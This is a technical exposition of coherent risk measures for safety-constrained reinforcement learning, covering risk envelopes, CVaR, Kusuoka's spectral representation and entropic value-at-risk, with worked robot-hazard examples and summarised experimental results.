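The robot on the icy road met its value-at-risk cap only because the simulator had the frequency of ice exactly right. Coherent measures leave room for some error of this kind, and a theorem specifies how much. Suppose an episode has finitely many possible outcomes. A risk measure is coherent exactly when there is a set M of probability models such that

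ρ(C) = max over Q in M of E_Q[C],

where E_Q[C] is the mean cost if the outcomes have the probabilities in Q. Majumdar and Pavone call M the risk envelope and describe the choice of Q as adversarial: an opponent looks at the cost and picks the model that makes its mean as high as possible. For the plain mean, the envelope holds a single model, the simulator's own probabilities P. For the worst case, it holds every model there is.

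The theorem is older than its use in finance. Föllmer and Knispel, in *Convex Risk Measures*, trace it to the statistician Peter Huber, who proved it for finitely many outcomes and called such measures "upper expectations". In the late 1980s the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler relaxed the usual axioms of rational choice and arrived at much the same formula. In their version, a person judges each option by its worst expected utility over a set of beliefs.

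### Why the two descriptions agree

For any set of models, we can define ρ as the largest expected cost over the set. The four axioms then follow from properties of ordinary averages.

- Monotonicity: if C ≤ C′ in every outcome, then E_Q[C] ≤ E_Q[C′] under every model, so the largest mean of C is no higher than the largest mean of C′.
- Translation invariance: a fixed extra cost c raises the mean by c under every model, so it raises the largest mean by c.
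- Positive homogeneity: multiplying the cost by λ ≥ 0 multiplies every mean by λ, including the largest.
- Subadditivity: let Q be the worst model for the total C + C′. Then ρ(C + C′) = E_Q[C] + E_Q[C′], which is at most ρ(C) + ρ(C′), because Q need not be the worst model for either cost alone.

To prove the converse, we start with a coherent measure ρ and look for a set of models whose worst expected cost equals ρ. We call a cost acceptable if its risk is at most 0, and treat each cost as a point with one coordinate per outcome. By subadditivity and positive homogeneity, sums and positive multiples of acceptable costs are acceptable, so the acceptable costs form a convex cone with its tip at zero. The cone includes its boundary because ρ is continuous. Let M be the set of all models under which every acceptable cost has a mean of at most 0.

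The mean of C under every model in M is at most ρ(C). By translation invariance, C − ρ(C) has risk 0, so it is acceptable and its mean under every model in M is at most 0.

Some models in M also give C a mean as close to ρ(C) as we like. For any ε > 0, the cost C − ρ(C) + ε has risk ε, so it lies outside the cone, and a flat surface through the tip separates it from the cone. This means we can give each outcome a weight so that the weighted sum is at most 0 for every acceptable cost and positive for C − ρ(C) + ε. No weight is negative, because a cost of −1 in one outcome and 0 elsewhere is acceptable, and its weighted sum is minus the weight on that outcome. After we rescale them to total 1, the weights are a probability model in M, and the mean of C under it is above ρ(C) − ε. Since M is closed and bounded, the mean of C equals ρ(C) under one of its models.

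*Coherent Risk Measures on General Probability Spaces* (Delbaen, 2000) extends the argument to infinitely many outcomes. That case needs one more condition, the Fatou property, which requires that if a bounded sequence of costs converges to C, the risk of C can't exceed the limit of the risks of the costs in the sequence. Without this condition, some of the separating weights may not be ordinary probabilities.

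Value-at-risk has no envelope, so it cannot be written as the worst expected cost over a set of models. For example, the two independent hazards that each cost 100 in 4% of episodes both have a value-at-risk of 0 at the 95% level. Every model in an envelope would therefore have to give each hazard a probability of 0. The expected total cost would then be 0 under every model, but the value-at-risk of the total is 100.

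Convex risk measures have a similar formula with a penalty in it:

ρ(C) = max over Q of { E_Q[C] − a(Q) }.

Föllmer and Knispel interpret the penalty a(Q) as indicating how seriously to take each model. For the entropic risk measure it is KL(Q, P)/β, where the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q, P) = E_Q[log(Q/P)] measures how far Q is from P. For the single hazard with β = 0.05, the adversary raises the probability from 4% to 86%. This gives a mean of 86.1 and a penalty of 47.5, whose difference is the 38.6 found earlier. When the damage doubles, the mean under each model doubles but the penalty stays the same, so the adversary chooses a more extreme model. The entropic measure therefore gives large damages more than proportional weight.

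### The envelope of CVaR

For CVaR, the envelope consists of the models in which no outcome is more than 1/(1−α) times as likely as in the simulator:

Q(ω) ≤ P(ω)/(1−α) for every outcome ω.

At α = 0.95 the factor is 20, and at 0.99 it is 100.

To see that every model in the envelope must obey this limit, consider a cost of 1 in a single outcome ω and 0 elsewhere. Its mean under Q is Q(ω), and its CVaR is P(ω)/(1−α), or 1 if that is smaller. The mean can't exceed the CVaR, which gives the limit. Conversely, suppose Q obeys the limit. Since C ≤ t + (C−t)+ for every t,

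E_Q[C] ≤ t + E_Q[(C−t)+] ≤ t + E[(C−t)+]/(1−α).

By the minimisation formula, the minimum of the right-hand side over t is CVaR. The mean under Q therefore never exceeds CVaR, so Q belongs to the envelope.

With a single hazard, the adversary multiplies the 4% probability by 20, so the damage of 100 occurs in 80% of episodes and the mean is 80, which is the CVaR. With both independent hazards present, the adversary first raises the probability that they coincide from 0.16% to 3.2%, then assigns the remaining 96.8% to episodes with exactly one hazard. The mean is then 0.032 × 200 + 0.968 × 100 = 103.2. The adversary could raise the probability of either hazard alone to 80%, but no single model in the envelope gives both hazards that probability, because they would have to coincide in at least 60% of episodes and the limit is 3.2%.

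Other coherent measures have differently shaped envelopes. Entropic value-at-risk limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of the largest factor, and the models for mean-semideviation shift probability towards costs above the mean.

### Reweighting whole trajectories

When C is the cumulative cost, an outcome is a trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions in an episode. The cap CVaR_α(C) ≤ d therefore holds exactly when the expected cumulative cost is at most d under every model in which no trajectory is more than 1/(1−α) times as likely as in the simulator.

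This means a CVaR cap also caps the mean cost under some errors in the simulator. With a budget of 25, CVaR at 0.95 allows a hazard with damage 100 to occur in up to 1.25% of simulated episodes. If the real frequency is 20 times as high, the hazard occurs in 25% of episodes and the mean cost is exactly 25. The guarantee covers only the mean, since the real CVaR at that frequency is 100, four times the budget.

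In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) described the adversary as multiplying the simulator's transition probabilities at each step by factors of its choice, as long as the product of the factors along any trajectory stays at or below 1/(1−α). An adversary that uses up most of this limit early in an episode has little left for later.

Suppose a robot crosses two icy patches and skids on each with probability 10%, independently, at a cost of 50 per skid. At α = 0.95, the adversary can multiply the probability of any sequence of outcomes by at most 20. Making the first skid certain takes a factor of 10, which leaves a factor of 2 to raise the probability of the second skid to 20%. The expected cost is then 50 + 10 = 60, which equals the CVaR of the total cost. In nested risk measures, the adversary can use a factor of 20 at every step, so it would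 make both skids certain and raise the expected cost to 100.

Chow and colleagues let each factor depend only on the states before and after the step, which in general is too little information for the adversary to reach CVaR. Suppose there are three fair coin flips, with a cost of 1 for each head, and α = 0.5, so the limit is 2. The worst half of the eight sequences is the four with at least two heads, so CVaR is (3 + 2 + 2 + 2)/4 = 2.25. To reach this, the adversary must leave the third flip fair after two heads, but force a head if the first flip was a tail and the second a head. If the state records only the latest flip, the adversary can't tell these cases apart. The adversary can distinguish them if the state also includes the running total.

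The formulation in Grand-Clément's *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) avoids the difficulty by letting the adversary's transition probabilities depend on the whole history. Static CVaR, which applies once to the whole cumulative cost, then becomes a robust decision process, in which the agent faces the worst transition probabilities from a given set. Most algorithms for such problems assume rectangularity, meaning that the adversary's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choices in others. The shared limit breaks this assumption, and Grand-Clément warns that the resulting problems are typically hard to optimise. Chow and colleagues had proposed an algorithm that tracks how much of the limit is left, but later counterexamples showed that it can return a suboptimal policy, as Godbout and Durand recount in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025).

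### How much simulator error the cap covers

Over a long episode, small errors in the simulator's transition probabilities can multiply past the factor of 20. If each transition on some trajectory is really 1.03 times as likely as in the simulator, a 100-step trajectory is 1.03¹⁰⁰, or about 19, times as likely. Over 1,000 steps, an error of 0.3% per step is enough to reach the limit. So the CVaR cap covers a large error in one rare event much better than a slight error in something that matters at every step, such as tyre grip. A policy may still keep its mean cost within the budget under a model outside the envelope, but the cap doesn't guarantee it.

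If the policy chooses actions at random, the adversary reweights those choices too. Grand-Clément notes that the set of models then depends on the policy. If an agent takes a dangerous action in 1% of episodes, the adversary can raise that to 20%, even though the designer knows exactly how often the agent chooses that action. Godbout and Durand consider only deterministic policies, partly to keep the risk from the agent's random choices separate from the risk from the environment.

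A designer may also be unsure which of several simulators is right and assign a probability to each. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) shows that under CVaR, a single limit then applies to how much the adversary can multiply probabilities across both the choice of simulator and the transitions inside it. Suppose the limit is 20 and the designer gives a 10% probability to a simulator with worn brakes. The adversary can make worn brakes certain with a factor of 10, which leaves a factor of 2 for making bad transitions in that simulator more likely.

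In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) first average over the luck inside each simulator, then apply the risk measure only to the uncertainty about which simulator is right. If the designer is certain of the simulator, the single hazard then scores its mean of 4, even under CVaR. This may suit the operator of a large fleet whose luck averages out, but not someone worried about one catastrophic episode.

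### Events with probability zero

Reweighting multiplies probabilities, so it can't affect an event with zero probability in the simulator. If the simulator contains no pedestrians, the robot never hits one in simulation, and multiplying a probability of zero by 20 still gives zero. Raising α or capping the worst simulated case doesn't help either.

Delbaen saw this dependence as fairly mild because banks and their regulators may disagree about probabilities and need to agree only on which events are possible. This is a strong requirement for a simulator. If friction is always 0.8 in the simulator and nothing else is random, a real robot on a surface with friction 0.79 may follow a trajectory to which the simulator gives probability zero. The CVaR cap guarantees nothing about this robot, although the simulator is nearly right.

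The representation theorem doesn't require a simulator, since any set of models defines a coherent measure. Föllmer and Knispel describe the models in the envelope as playing the role of stress tests, and a designer can add a model by hand. For example, the designer can build a second simulator with pedestrians, compute CVaR in both and cap the larger value. That value is the highest expected cost over the two envelopes combined, so it is also coherent. It accounts for pedestrians only because the designer thought to include them.

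### Coherent measures that ignore a disaster

A coherent risk measure can still ignore a hazard if its models are badly chosen. Let ρ(C) be the mean cost over the 96% of episodes in which the single hazard does not occur. The envelope contains only one model, so the measure satisfies all four axioms, but that model gives the hazard a probability of 0. The hazard therefore adds nothing to the measured risk, whether the damage is 100 or 100 billion. An engineer who deletes the test runs in which the robot's software crashed and averages the rest is using a measure of this kind.

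Artzner and colleagues proposed another axiom, relevance, to exclude such measures. In terms of costs, it requires that any cost that is never negative and is positive in at least one outcome has positive risk. Delbaen's version applies only to costs that are positive with positive probability. Value-at-risk at the 95% level fails this test because it gives the single hazard a risk of 0.

Delbaen proves that a coherent measure with the Fatou property is relevant exactly when its envelope contains a model that gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the simulator. When there are finitely many outcomes, relevance means that each possible outcome has positive probability under some model in the envelope. The average of these models gives positive probability to every possible outcome, and it belongs to the envelope because the largest envelope for a given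 measure is convex. CVaR is relevant because its envelope contains the simulator.

Relevance requires the risk to be positive, but not large. For example, a weighted average that puts 99.9% on the measure that ignores the hazard and 0.1% on the ordinary mean is coherent and relevant, but it assigns the single hazard a risk of 0.004. Under a risk budget of 25, this measure would allow a hazard with a probability of 4% to cause damage of up to 625,000. A designer who requires relevance still has to check how much weight the measure gives to disasters.

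Law invariance gives a stronger guarantee: the risk is at least the mean, which is 4 for the single hazard. This follows from the earlier argument about shifting a cost among equally likely outcomes, and also from the envelope. If the hazard is one of 25 equally likely outcomes, an envelope that contains a model ignoring it must also contain the models that ignore each of the others, and the average of all 25 models is the simulator's own distribution.

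This argument relies on equally likely outcomes that can be swapped. If the designer lists only two outcomes, the hazard at 4% and everything else at 96%, two different costs never have the same distribution, so every measure is trivially law-invariant, including the one that ignores the hazard. *Kusuoka Representations of Coherent Risk Measures in General Probability Spaces* (2013) shows that the standard theory of law-invariant coherent measures carries over to finite spaces if the measure extends coherently to a family that covers all finite discrete distributions. The measure that ignores the hazard has no such extension, because the extension would also apply to the 25-outcome simulator, where the risk must be at least 4.

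## Kusuoka and spectral representations

Law invariance excludes measures that ignore a hazard, and it also limits the form a coherent measure can take. In 2001 Shigeo Kusuoka proved that every law-invariant coherent measure combines CVaRs at different levels. A designer who accepts the four axioms and law invariance therefore only has to choose how much weight to give each level.

### Law invariance and comonotone additivity

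A law-invariant measure depends only on the distribution of the cost, so very different hazards can have the same risk. For example, if a delivery robot hits a parked car in 4% of episodes and drops its load in another 4%, and either accident costs 100, both hazards have the same risk. Any risk measure computed from only a list of episode costs is law-invariant, because the list doesn't show what caused each cost.

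Stress tests usually break law invariance. Suppose the designer runs a second simulator in which parked cars are three times as common, and takes the higher of the two mean costs. The collision now scores 12 and the dropped load still scores 4. Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, mentions the worst mean over two models as a coherent measure that his theory does not cover. The designer may have good reasons to worry more about collisions, so law invariance can rule out measures that a designer would reasonably want.

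Two costs are comonotone if they never move in opposite directions from one outcome to another. A measure is comonotone additive if

ρ(C + C′) = ρ(C) + ρ(C′) for all comonotone C and C′.

Costs that rise and fall together can't offset each other, so their combined risk should equal the sum of their separate risks. CVaR and value-at-risk both have this property. The entropic measure does not, since it adds a penalty when two robots always suffer the same fault together.

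A measure can be coherent and law-invariant without being comonotone additive. Suppose 20% of days are icy. A robot suffers wear that costs 10 on every icy day, and on a fifth of those days it also crashes, which costs another 100. The designer computes two coherent measures and uses the larger.

| | Half the mean plus half CVaR at 0.95 | CVaR at 0.8 | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wear | 6 | 10 | 10 |
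| Crash | 42 | 20 | 42 |
| Both together | 48 | 30 | 48 |

For each of the two measures, the value for the total cost equals the sum of the values for its parts. Their maximum gives 48 for the total but 52 for the sum of the parts, a discount of 4, even though the crash only happens on days with wear. The discount arises because one measure is larger for the crash cost and the other is larger for the wear cost.

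### Kusuoka's theorem

Kusuoka (2001), in *On Law Invariant Coherent Risk Measures*, proved that a measure is coherent and law-invariant and has the Fatou property exactly when there is a set W of weightings such that

ρ(C) = sup over m in W of ∫ CVaR_α(C) m(dα).

A weighting m is a probability distribution over the levels α from 0 to 1, where CVaR at level 0 is the mean and at level 1 the worst case. The table above shows a measure with two weightings. The theorem assumes bounded costs and a probability space without atoms, meaning we can split any event with positive probability into less likely ones. A simulator that draws a random number uniformly between 0 and 1 meets this condition. Jouini, Schachermayer and Touzi later extended the theorem. On atomless spaces, law invariance already implies the Fatou property.

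The proof starts from the risk envelope, where each model multiplies the probability of every outcome by some factor. If the measure is law-invariant, we can shuffle these factors among equally likely outcomes and the resulting model is still in the envelope. The adversary therefore gives the largest factor to the largest cost, the next largest factor to the next largest cost, and so on.

For example, take four equally likely outcomes with costs 0, 0, 10 and 100, and a model with the factors 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6 in some order. The worst shuffle has a mean of (1.2 × 10 + 1.6 × 100)/4 = 43. We can also build these factors up in steps of 0.4. Every outcome has a factor of at least 0.4, which contributes 0.4 times the mean. The next step applies to the three highest costs, which have a total probability of 0.75, so it contributes 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 times their average. The remaining steps contribute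 0.2 times the average of the top two costs and 0.1 times the highest. Each of these averages is a CVaR:

0.4 × 27.5 + 0.3 × 36.7 + 0.2 × 55 + 0.1 × 100 = 43.

Each model in the envelope gives a weighting of CVaR levels in this way, and the risk is the largest weighted average of CVaR over all the models.

### A single weighting and its spectrum

Acerbi studied the measures that need only one weighting and called them spectral risk measures. He wrote them as weighted averages of quantiles,

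ρ(C) = ∫ σ(u) VaR_u(C) du, with u from 0 to 1,

where the function σ is the spectrum. CVaR at level α spreads its weight evenly over the quantiles above α, with density 1/(1−α). If the weighting m puts weight on several levels, the quantile at u receives a share from every level at or below u, so

σ(u) = ∫ over α ≤ u of m(dα)/(1−α).

Pichler and Shapiro (2018) also give the inverse in *Uniqueness of Kusuoka Representations*. The total weight on levels up to u is (1−u)σ(u) + ∫_0^u σ(v) dv.

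In a risk measure that is half the mean plus half CVaR at 0.95, the mean adds 0.5 to the spectrum everywhere, and CVaR adds 0.5/0.05 = 10 above 0.95. The spectrum is therefore 0.5 below 0.95 and 10.5 above it, and it integrates to 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 10.5 = 1.

For the two independent hazards, the mean of the total is 8 and its CVaR is 103.2, so the measure equals 4 + 51.6 = 55.6. The spectrum gives the same answer. The quantiles of the total are 0 up to level 0.9216, then 100 up to 0.9984, then 200. The part between 0.9216 and 0.95 contributes 0.5 × 0.0284 × 100 = 1.42, and the part above 0.95 contributes 10.5 × (0.0484 × 100 + 0.0016 × 200) = 54.18.

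Kusuoka proved that a law-invariant coherent measure with the Fatou property has a single weighting exactly when it is comonotone additive. A single weighting implies additivity because the quantiles of comonotone costs add up, and so does any weighted average of them. Conversely, if the measure is additive, the worst weighting for the sum of two comonotone costs must also be the worst for each cost separately, since otherwise the separate risks would add up to more than the risk of the sum. Kusuoka extends this to find one weighting that is the worst for every cost. Entropic value-at-risk and mean-semideviation are both law-invariant and coherent, but each needs more than one weighting, so neither is comonotone additive.

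### Distortion measures

Insurers reached the same measures by changing probabilities instead of weighting quantiles. A distortion measure applies an increasing function g, with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1, to the probability of exceeding each cost level. For a cost that is never negative,

ρ(C) = ∫ g(P(C > x)) dx, with x from 0 upwards.

A distortion measure is the mean when g(p) = p and CVaR when g(p) = min(p/(1−α), 1). When g is concave, the measure is coherent and equals the spectral measure with σ(u) = g′(1−u). Acerbi noted that his main theorem closely resembled one that Shaun Wang had published on insurance premiums a few years before the coherence axioms appeared.

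For half the mean plus half CVaR at 0.95, g(p) is 10.5p up to 5% and 0.5 + 0.5p above. The two independent hazards produce a positive cost in 7.84% of episodes and a cost above 100 in 0.16%. The first 100 of cost therefore contributes 100 × 0.5392 = 53.92, and the next 100 contributes 100 × 0.0168 = 1.68. The total is again 55.6.

### Why the weights cannot fall

Acerbi proved that a spectral formula gives a coherent measure exactly when the weights are non-negative, add up to 1 and never decrease as costs rise. A negative weight breaks monotonicity, and a total other than 1 breaks translation invariance. If the weights decrease anywhere, subadditivity fails, which can be shown with two costs that swap values on two small slices of probability.

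| | 94% of episodes | 1% | 1% | 4% | VaR at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cost | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Second cost | 0 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 0 | 3 | 3 | 20 | 3 |

Let a be the weight on the quantiles between 0.94 and 0.95, and b the weight on those between 0.95 and 0.96. From these two slices, each cost contributes a + 2b and the total contributes 3a + 3b. The other episodes contribute equally to both sides. Subadditivity therefore requires 3a + 3b ≤ 2a + 4b, which means a ≤ b. We can place the two slices anywhere, so the spectrum can't decrease at any point. Conversely, a non-decreasing spectrum gives a mixture of CVaRs, and any such mixture is coherent.

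Value-at-risk puts all its weight on a single quantile and none on the worse ones. In the table, its weight falls in the lower slice, so a = 1 and b = 0, and the total scores 3 while the two costs score 1 each. Acerbi summarised the result as "a measure is coherent if it assigns bigger weights to worse cases", though equal weights are also allowed. The trimmed version of CVaR that Cont and colleagues found to be robust also fails this condition, because it gives the very worst outcomes zero weight.

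Within these limits Acerbi saw no financial reason to prefer one spectrum to another and left the choice to the investor's attitude to risk. *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2024) lists a smooth alternative to CVaR whose spectrum at level 0.95 is σ(u) = 20u¹⁹. This is the probability density of the largest of 20 uniform random numbers, so the measure equals the expected highest cost among 20 independent episodes. The table applies five measures to hazards that each cost 100 in 4% of episodes.

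| Measure | One hazard | Two independent hazards | Two hazards that always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR at 0.95 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Mean | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Half mean, half CVaR at 0.95 | 42 | 55.6 | 84 |
| Expected worst of 20 episodes | 55.8 | 83.6 | 111.6 |
| CVaR at 0.95 | 80 | 103.2 | 160 |

The blend of mean and CVaR also depends on costs outside the tail, which CVaR excludes. A policy that costs 80 in every episode has the same CVaR as the single hazard, but the blend is 80 for that policy and 42 for the hazard.

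### Adding up the parts of a cumulative cost

Subadditivity makes it safe to split a budget among the parts of a cumulative cost. If the measure is also comonotone additive, no smaller sum of part budgets would be safe in general, because the parts might be comonotone, and then the risk of the total equals the sum of the separate risks. The maximum of two measures is not comonotone additive. Under that measure, the separate risks of wear and crashes summed to 52, but no dependence between the two can raise the risk of their total above 48, so splitting the budget wastes at least 4.

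Comonotone additivity also lets a designer calculate how much a safeguard reduces risk. Suppose an emergency stop would limit the cumulative cost of any episode to 100. We can split the cumulative cost without the stop into the part up to 100 and the part above 100. Neither part decreases as the total grows, so the two are comonotone and their risks add up to the total risk. For the two independent hazards, the blend of mean and CVaR gives 53.92 for the part up to 100 and 1.68 for the part above. Installing the stop therefore lowers the risk by 1.68, which a designer can compare with the reward it loses.

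The property helps much less when the parts are time steps, because a high cost at one step rarely coincides with high costs at all the others. When the steps are independent, their CVaRs can add up to almost twice the CVaR of the total.

### The smallest law-invariant coherent measure above value-at-risk

Kusuoka also proved that CVaR is the smallest law-invariant coherent measure that is at least as large as value-at-risk. The result holds for any level α strictly between 0 and 1 and for bounded costs on a space without atoms. More precisely, if a law-invariant coherent measure ρ satisfies ρ(C) ≥ VaR_α(C) for every such cost C, then ρ(C) ≥ CVaR_α(C) for every such cost.

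To see why, suppose a cost is 1 with probability p, slightly above 1−α, and 0 otherwise. Its value-at-risk is 1, so its risk under ρ must be at least 1. Its CVaR at level s is p/(1−s), or 1 if that is smaller. A weighted average of these CVaRs can reach 1 only if all the weight is on levels s ≥ 1−p. Letting p approach 1−α gives a weighting with all its weight on levels of α or higher. CVaR never falls as the level rises, so the risk of any cost under this weighting is at least its CVaR at α.

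The result fails without law invariance. In the single-hazard example, a counterexample is the average cost over the worst 1% of episodes after excluding those in which the hazard occurs. This measure is coherent and never below value-at-risk at 0.95, because a cost is at or above its value-at-risk in at least 5% of episodes, and excluding the hazard's 4% leaves at least 1%. But it assigns the hazard a risk of 0, while CVaR assigns it 80.

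CVaR is therefore the least strict coherent cap that guarantees a chance constraint, among those that depend only on the distribution of cost. It is a conservative bound on value-at-risk, but every other law-invariant coherent bound, such as entropic value-at-risk, is at least as conservative.

Mixing the mean into CVaR loses the guarantee because it puts weight on levels below α. A hazard that costs 100 in 6% of episodes has a value-at-risk of 100 at the 95% level, but half the mean plus half CVaR gives 3 + 50 = 53. A policy with this hazard would meet a cap of 60 on the blend but violate the chance constraint at 60. If costs are never negative, a cap of d on this blend keeps CVaR, and therefore value-at-risk, at or below 2d.

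### Uniqueness and finite samples

Kusuoka proved that if a risk measure can be represented by a single weighting, that weighting is unique. *On Kusuoka representation of law invariant risk measures* shows that such a representation exists exactly when one model in the envelope generates all the others.

When a measure needs several weightings, the set of weightings is not unique. In the example with wear and crashes, adding the average of the two weightings to the set would never change the maximum. Pichler and Shapiro prove that there is still a unique smallest closed set, which every other closed set for the same measure contains. Two papers can therefore define the same measure by different sets of weightings, and reducing both sets to the smallest one will show that the measures are the same.

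The theorem can fail when a space has finitely many outcomes with unequal probabilities. Suppose there are only two outcomes, the hazard with probability 4% and everything else with probability 96%. The measure that ignores the hazard is law-invariant, but every weighted average of CVaRs gives the hazard at least its mean of 4. Pichler and Shapiro also construct counterexamples on larger spaces by averaging the cost only over outcomes that share a particular probability.

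Pichler and Shapiro prove that every law-invariant coherent measure on n equally likely outcomes has a Kusuoka representation, which covers a batch of n equally weighted test episodes. The result no longer applies if a designer reweights the episodes, for instance to correct for oversampling dangerous situations, but the designer can avoid the problem by starting from a spectral formula.

Acerbi estimates a spectral measure from a sample by sorting the n episodes by cost and taking a weighted average, with non-negative weights that add up to 1 and never fall as the cost rises. The result is a coherent measure for every n. For the blend of mean and CVaR and 1,000 episodes, the weight is 0.0005 on each of the 950 lowest-cost episodes and 0.0105 on each of the other 50. As n grows, the estimate converges to the true value if the mean is finite and the spectrum is bounded. A small sample can't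 distinguish between some spectra, though. For example, with 100 episodes, CVaR at 0.99 and at 0.999 both equal the cost of the worst episode.

### Spectral measures in reinforcement learning

The minimisation formula for CVaR extends to mixtures of CVaRs, with a separate threshold t for each level. These extra thresholds make general spectra harder to optimise. A CVaR agent can combine its running total, its discount factor and its single threshold into one number, but an agent with several thresholds has to track the running total and the discount factor separately.

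Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, trained agents to optimize spectral risk measures of the whole discounted return. Their method alternates between improving the policy for fixed thresholds and resetting the thresholds to the quantiles of the new policy's returns. They prove that a lower bound on the objective rises at each round, but not that the method finds the best policy. One of their tests used a lunar landing game with wind. The table shows returns, where higher is better, and their standard deviation across training runs.

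| Training objective | Mean return | Average over the worst 20% of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, standard algorithm | 32.7 ± 9.0 | −24.8 ± 23.4 |
| Mean, spectral algorithm | 27.4 ± 12.9 | −8.1 ± 17.4 |
| CVaR of the worst 20% | 22.3 ± 12.7 | −13.5 ± 14.5 |
| Half mean, half CVaR | 31.7 ± 11.2 | −2.9 ± 20.6 |

The agent trained on CVaR had a worse CVaR than the one trained on the blend, and even than one trained on the mean with the same algorithm. A perfect optimiser would have given the CVaR agent a CVaR at least as good as the others', so the training is at fault. Moghimi and Ku attribute the result to "blindness to success", the tendency of CVaR training to ignore good episodes. The differences are smaller than the spread between runs, so this is weak evidence for the blend.

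In a simpler simulated trading task, the differences were clear and in the expected direction. Training on CVaR gave an average of −0.21 over the worst 20% of episodes, compared with −0.68 for the blend, but the blend had about twice the mean return (1.11 against 0.56).

In *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, Moghimi and Ku (2025) trained agents on a fixed dataset to divide money among US shares, gold and cash. They tested them on the last fifth of a 20-year price history. Scores run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert one.

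| Weight on the mean | Mean score, test period | CVaR score, test period | Largest fall in portfolio value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2 ± 0.7 | 0.9 ± 1.7 | 24.2% |
| 0.2 | 84.5 ± 8.8 | 30.7 ± 15.9 | 15.3% |
| 0 (plain CVaR) | 87.4 ± 16.5 | 33.2 ± 40.6 | 24.5% |

Plain CVaR had a slightly better average CVaR on the test data, but its results varied far more between runs. The blend with a weight of 0.2 on the mean did better in the training period, with 28.6 against 22.7. The blend's main benefit here seems to be more stable training.

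In the same paper, Moghimi and Ku compared two agents trained from fixed datasets on simulated walking robots with random penalties. One trained on a blend with a weight of 0.2 on the mean, and the other, which was otherwise similar, trained on the mean alone. The blend raised the CVaR score from 69.8 to 81.9 on one robot, but lowered it from 56.6 to 43.4 on another and from 43.2 to 38.6 on a third. Moghimi and Ku suggest that estimates of the worst quantiles are noisy because they rest on few samples.

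These experiments all maximise a spectral measure of return. Kim and colleagues instead capped spectral measures of the cumulative cost, and proved that their method converges to the best policy when there are finitely many states and actions. They say that earlier methods for CVaR constraints guaranteed only a local optimum. In their continuous control tasks, their method earned the highest reward among the risk-constrained algorithms that met the constraints.

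Kim and colleagues approximate a smooth spectrum by a step function with M levels, which is a mixture of at most M CVaRs. The error is at most c_max σ(1)/((1−γ)M), where c_max is the largest cost at a single time step. For the spectrum 20u¹⁹, with c_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 2,000/M, so M must exceed 2,000 to guarantee an error below 1. The blend of mean and CVaR is itself a step function with two levels, so it has no approximation error and needs only one threshold.

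A designer who can't choose a spectrum can compare whole distributions instead. If a policy's CVaR is no higher than a trusted reference policy's at every level, then by Kusuoka's theorem the policy is no riskier under any law-invariant coherent measure. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) uses stochastic dominance, which orders whole distributions, to control all spectral measures at once when training language models on human feedback.

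## Entropic value-at-risk

CVaR is the least strict law-invariant coherent cap that guarantees a chance constraint, but minimising it over a whole episode is awkward because the algorithm has to keep a running total of the cost. Entropic value-at-risk (EVaR), which Ahmadi-Javid (2013) introduced in *Entropic value-at-risk*, is a stricter cap of the same kind. It depends on the episode's total cost C only through the expectation of exp(tC). Since exp(tC) is a product with one factor per step, an algorithm can minimise EVaR one step at a time.

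### From Chernoff's inequality to a risk measure

For any t > 0, the quantity exp(t(C−d)) is never negative, and it is greater than 1 whenever C exceeds d. Its mean is therefore at least the probability of exceeding d:

P(C > d) ≤ E[exp(t(C−d))] = exp(−td) E[exp(tC)].

This is Chernoff's inequality. Setting the right-hand side equal to 1−α and solving for d gives a budget that the cost exceeds with probability at most 1−α. Value-at-risk is no higher than this budget, whatever the value of t. EVaR is the tightest bound of this form:

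EVaR_α(C) = inf over t > 0 of (1/t) log(E[exp(tC)]/(1−α)).

The logarithm splits into two terms, the entropic risk of C with β = t and log(1/(1−α))/t. At α = 0.95 the second term is about 3/t. For the single hazard, which has a cost of 100 in 4% of episodes, the first term rises and the second falls as t grows.

| t | Entropic risk | Surcharge | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 11.4 | 149.8 | 161.2 |
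| 0.05 | 38.6 | 59.9 | 98.5 |
| 0.067 | 52.4 | 44.7 | 97.1 |
| 0.1 | 67.8 | 30.0 | 97.8 |

The minimum is 97.1, compared with a CVaR of 80.

Minimising over t restores positive homogeneity, which the entropic measure lacks. To see this, multiply the cost by λ > 0 and write s = λt. Then

(1/t) log(E[exp(tλC)]/(1−α)) = λ × (1/s) log(E[exp(sC)]/(1−α)).

As t runs over all positive numbers, so does s, so the smallest value on the left is λ times EVaR_α(C). If the designer records the damage as 1 instead of 100, the best t rises from 0.067 to 6.7 and EVaR becomes 0.971, which is the same risk in the new units. The designer chooses a level α, which has no units, and the minimisation finds the matching β.

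### The worst model within a relative-entropy limit

EVaR is also the worst expected cost over a set of models:

EVaR_α(C) = max of E_Q[C] over all Q with KL(Q, P) ≤ log(1/(1−α)).

Half of the proof comes from the penalty formula for the entropic measure, which implies that ρ_t(C) ≥ E_Q[C] − KL(Q, P)/t for every model Q. If Q is within the limit, the surcharge is at least KL(Q, P)/t, so ρ_t(C) plus the surcharge is at least E_Q[C] for every t. EVaR is the infimum of these sums over t, so it is also at least E_Q[C].

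The other half uses the model that multiplies each outcome's probability by exp(tC) and rescales the total to 1. The derivative of the EVaR expression with respect to t is zero exactly when this model's relative entropy equals log(1/(1−α)). At that t, the mean cost under the model equals the expression. Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler (2017), in *An Analytical Study of Norms and Banach Spaces*, prove the result for every cost whose exponential moments are finite near zero. In the exception they describe, the highest possible cost has probability 1−α or more, so the expression keeps falling as t grows and EVaR equals the worst case.

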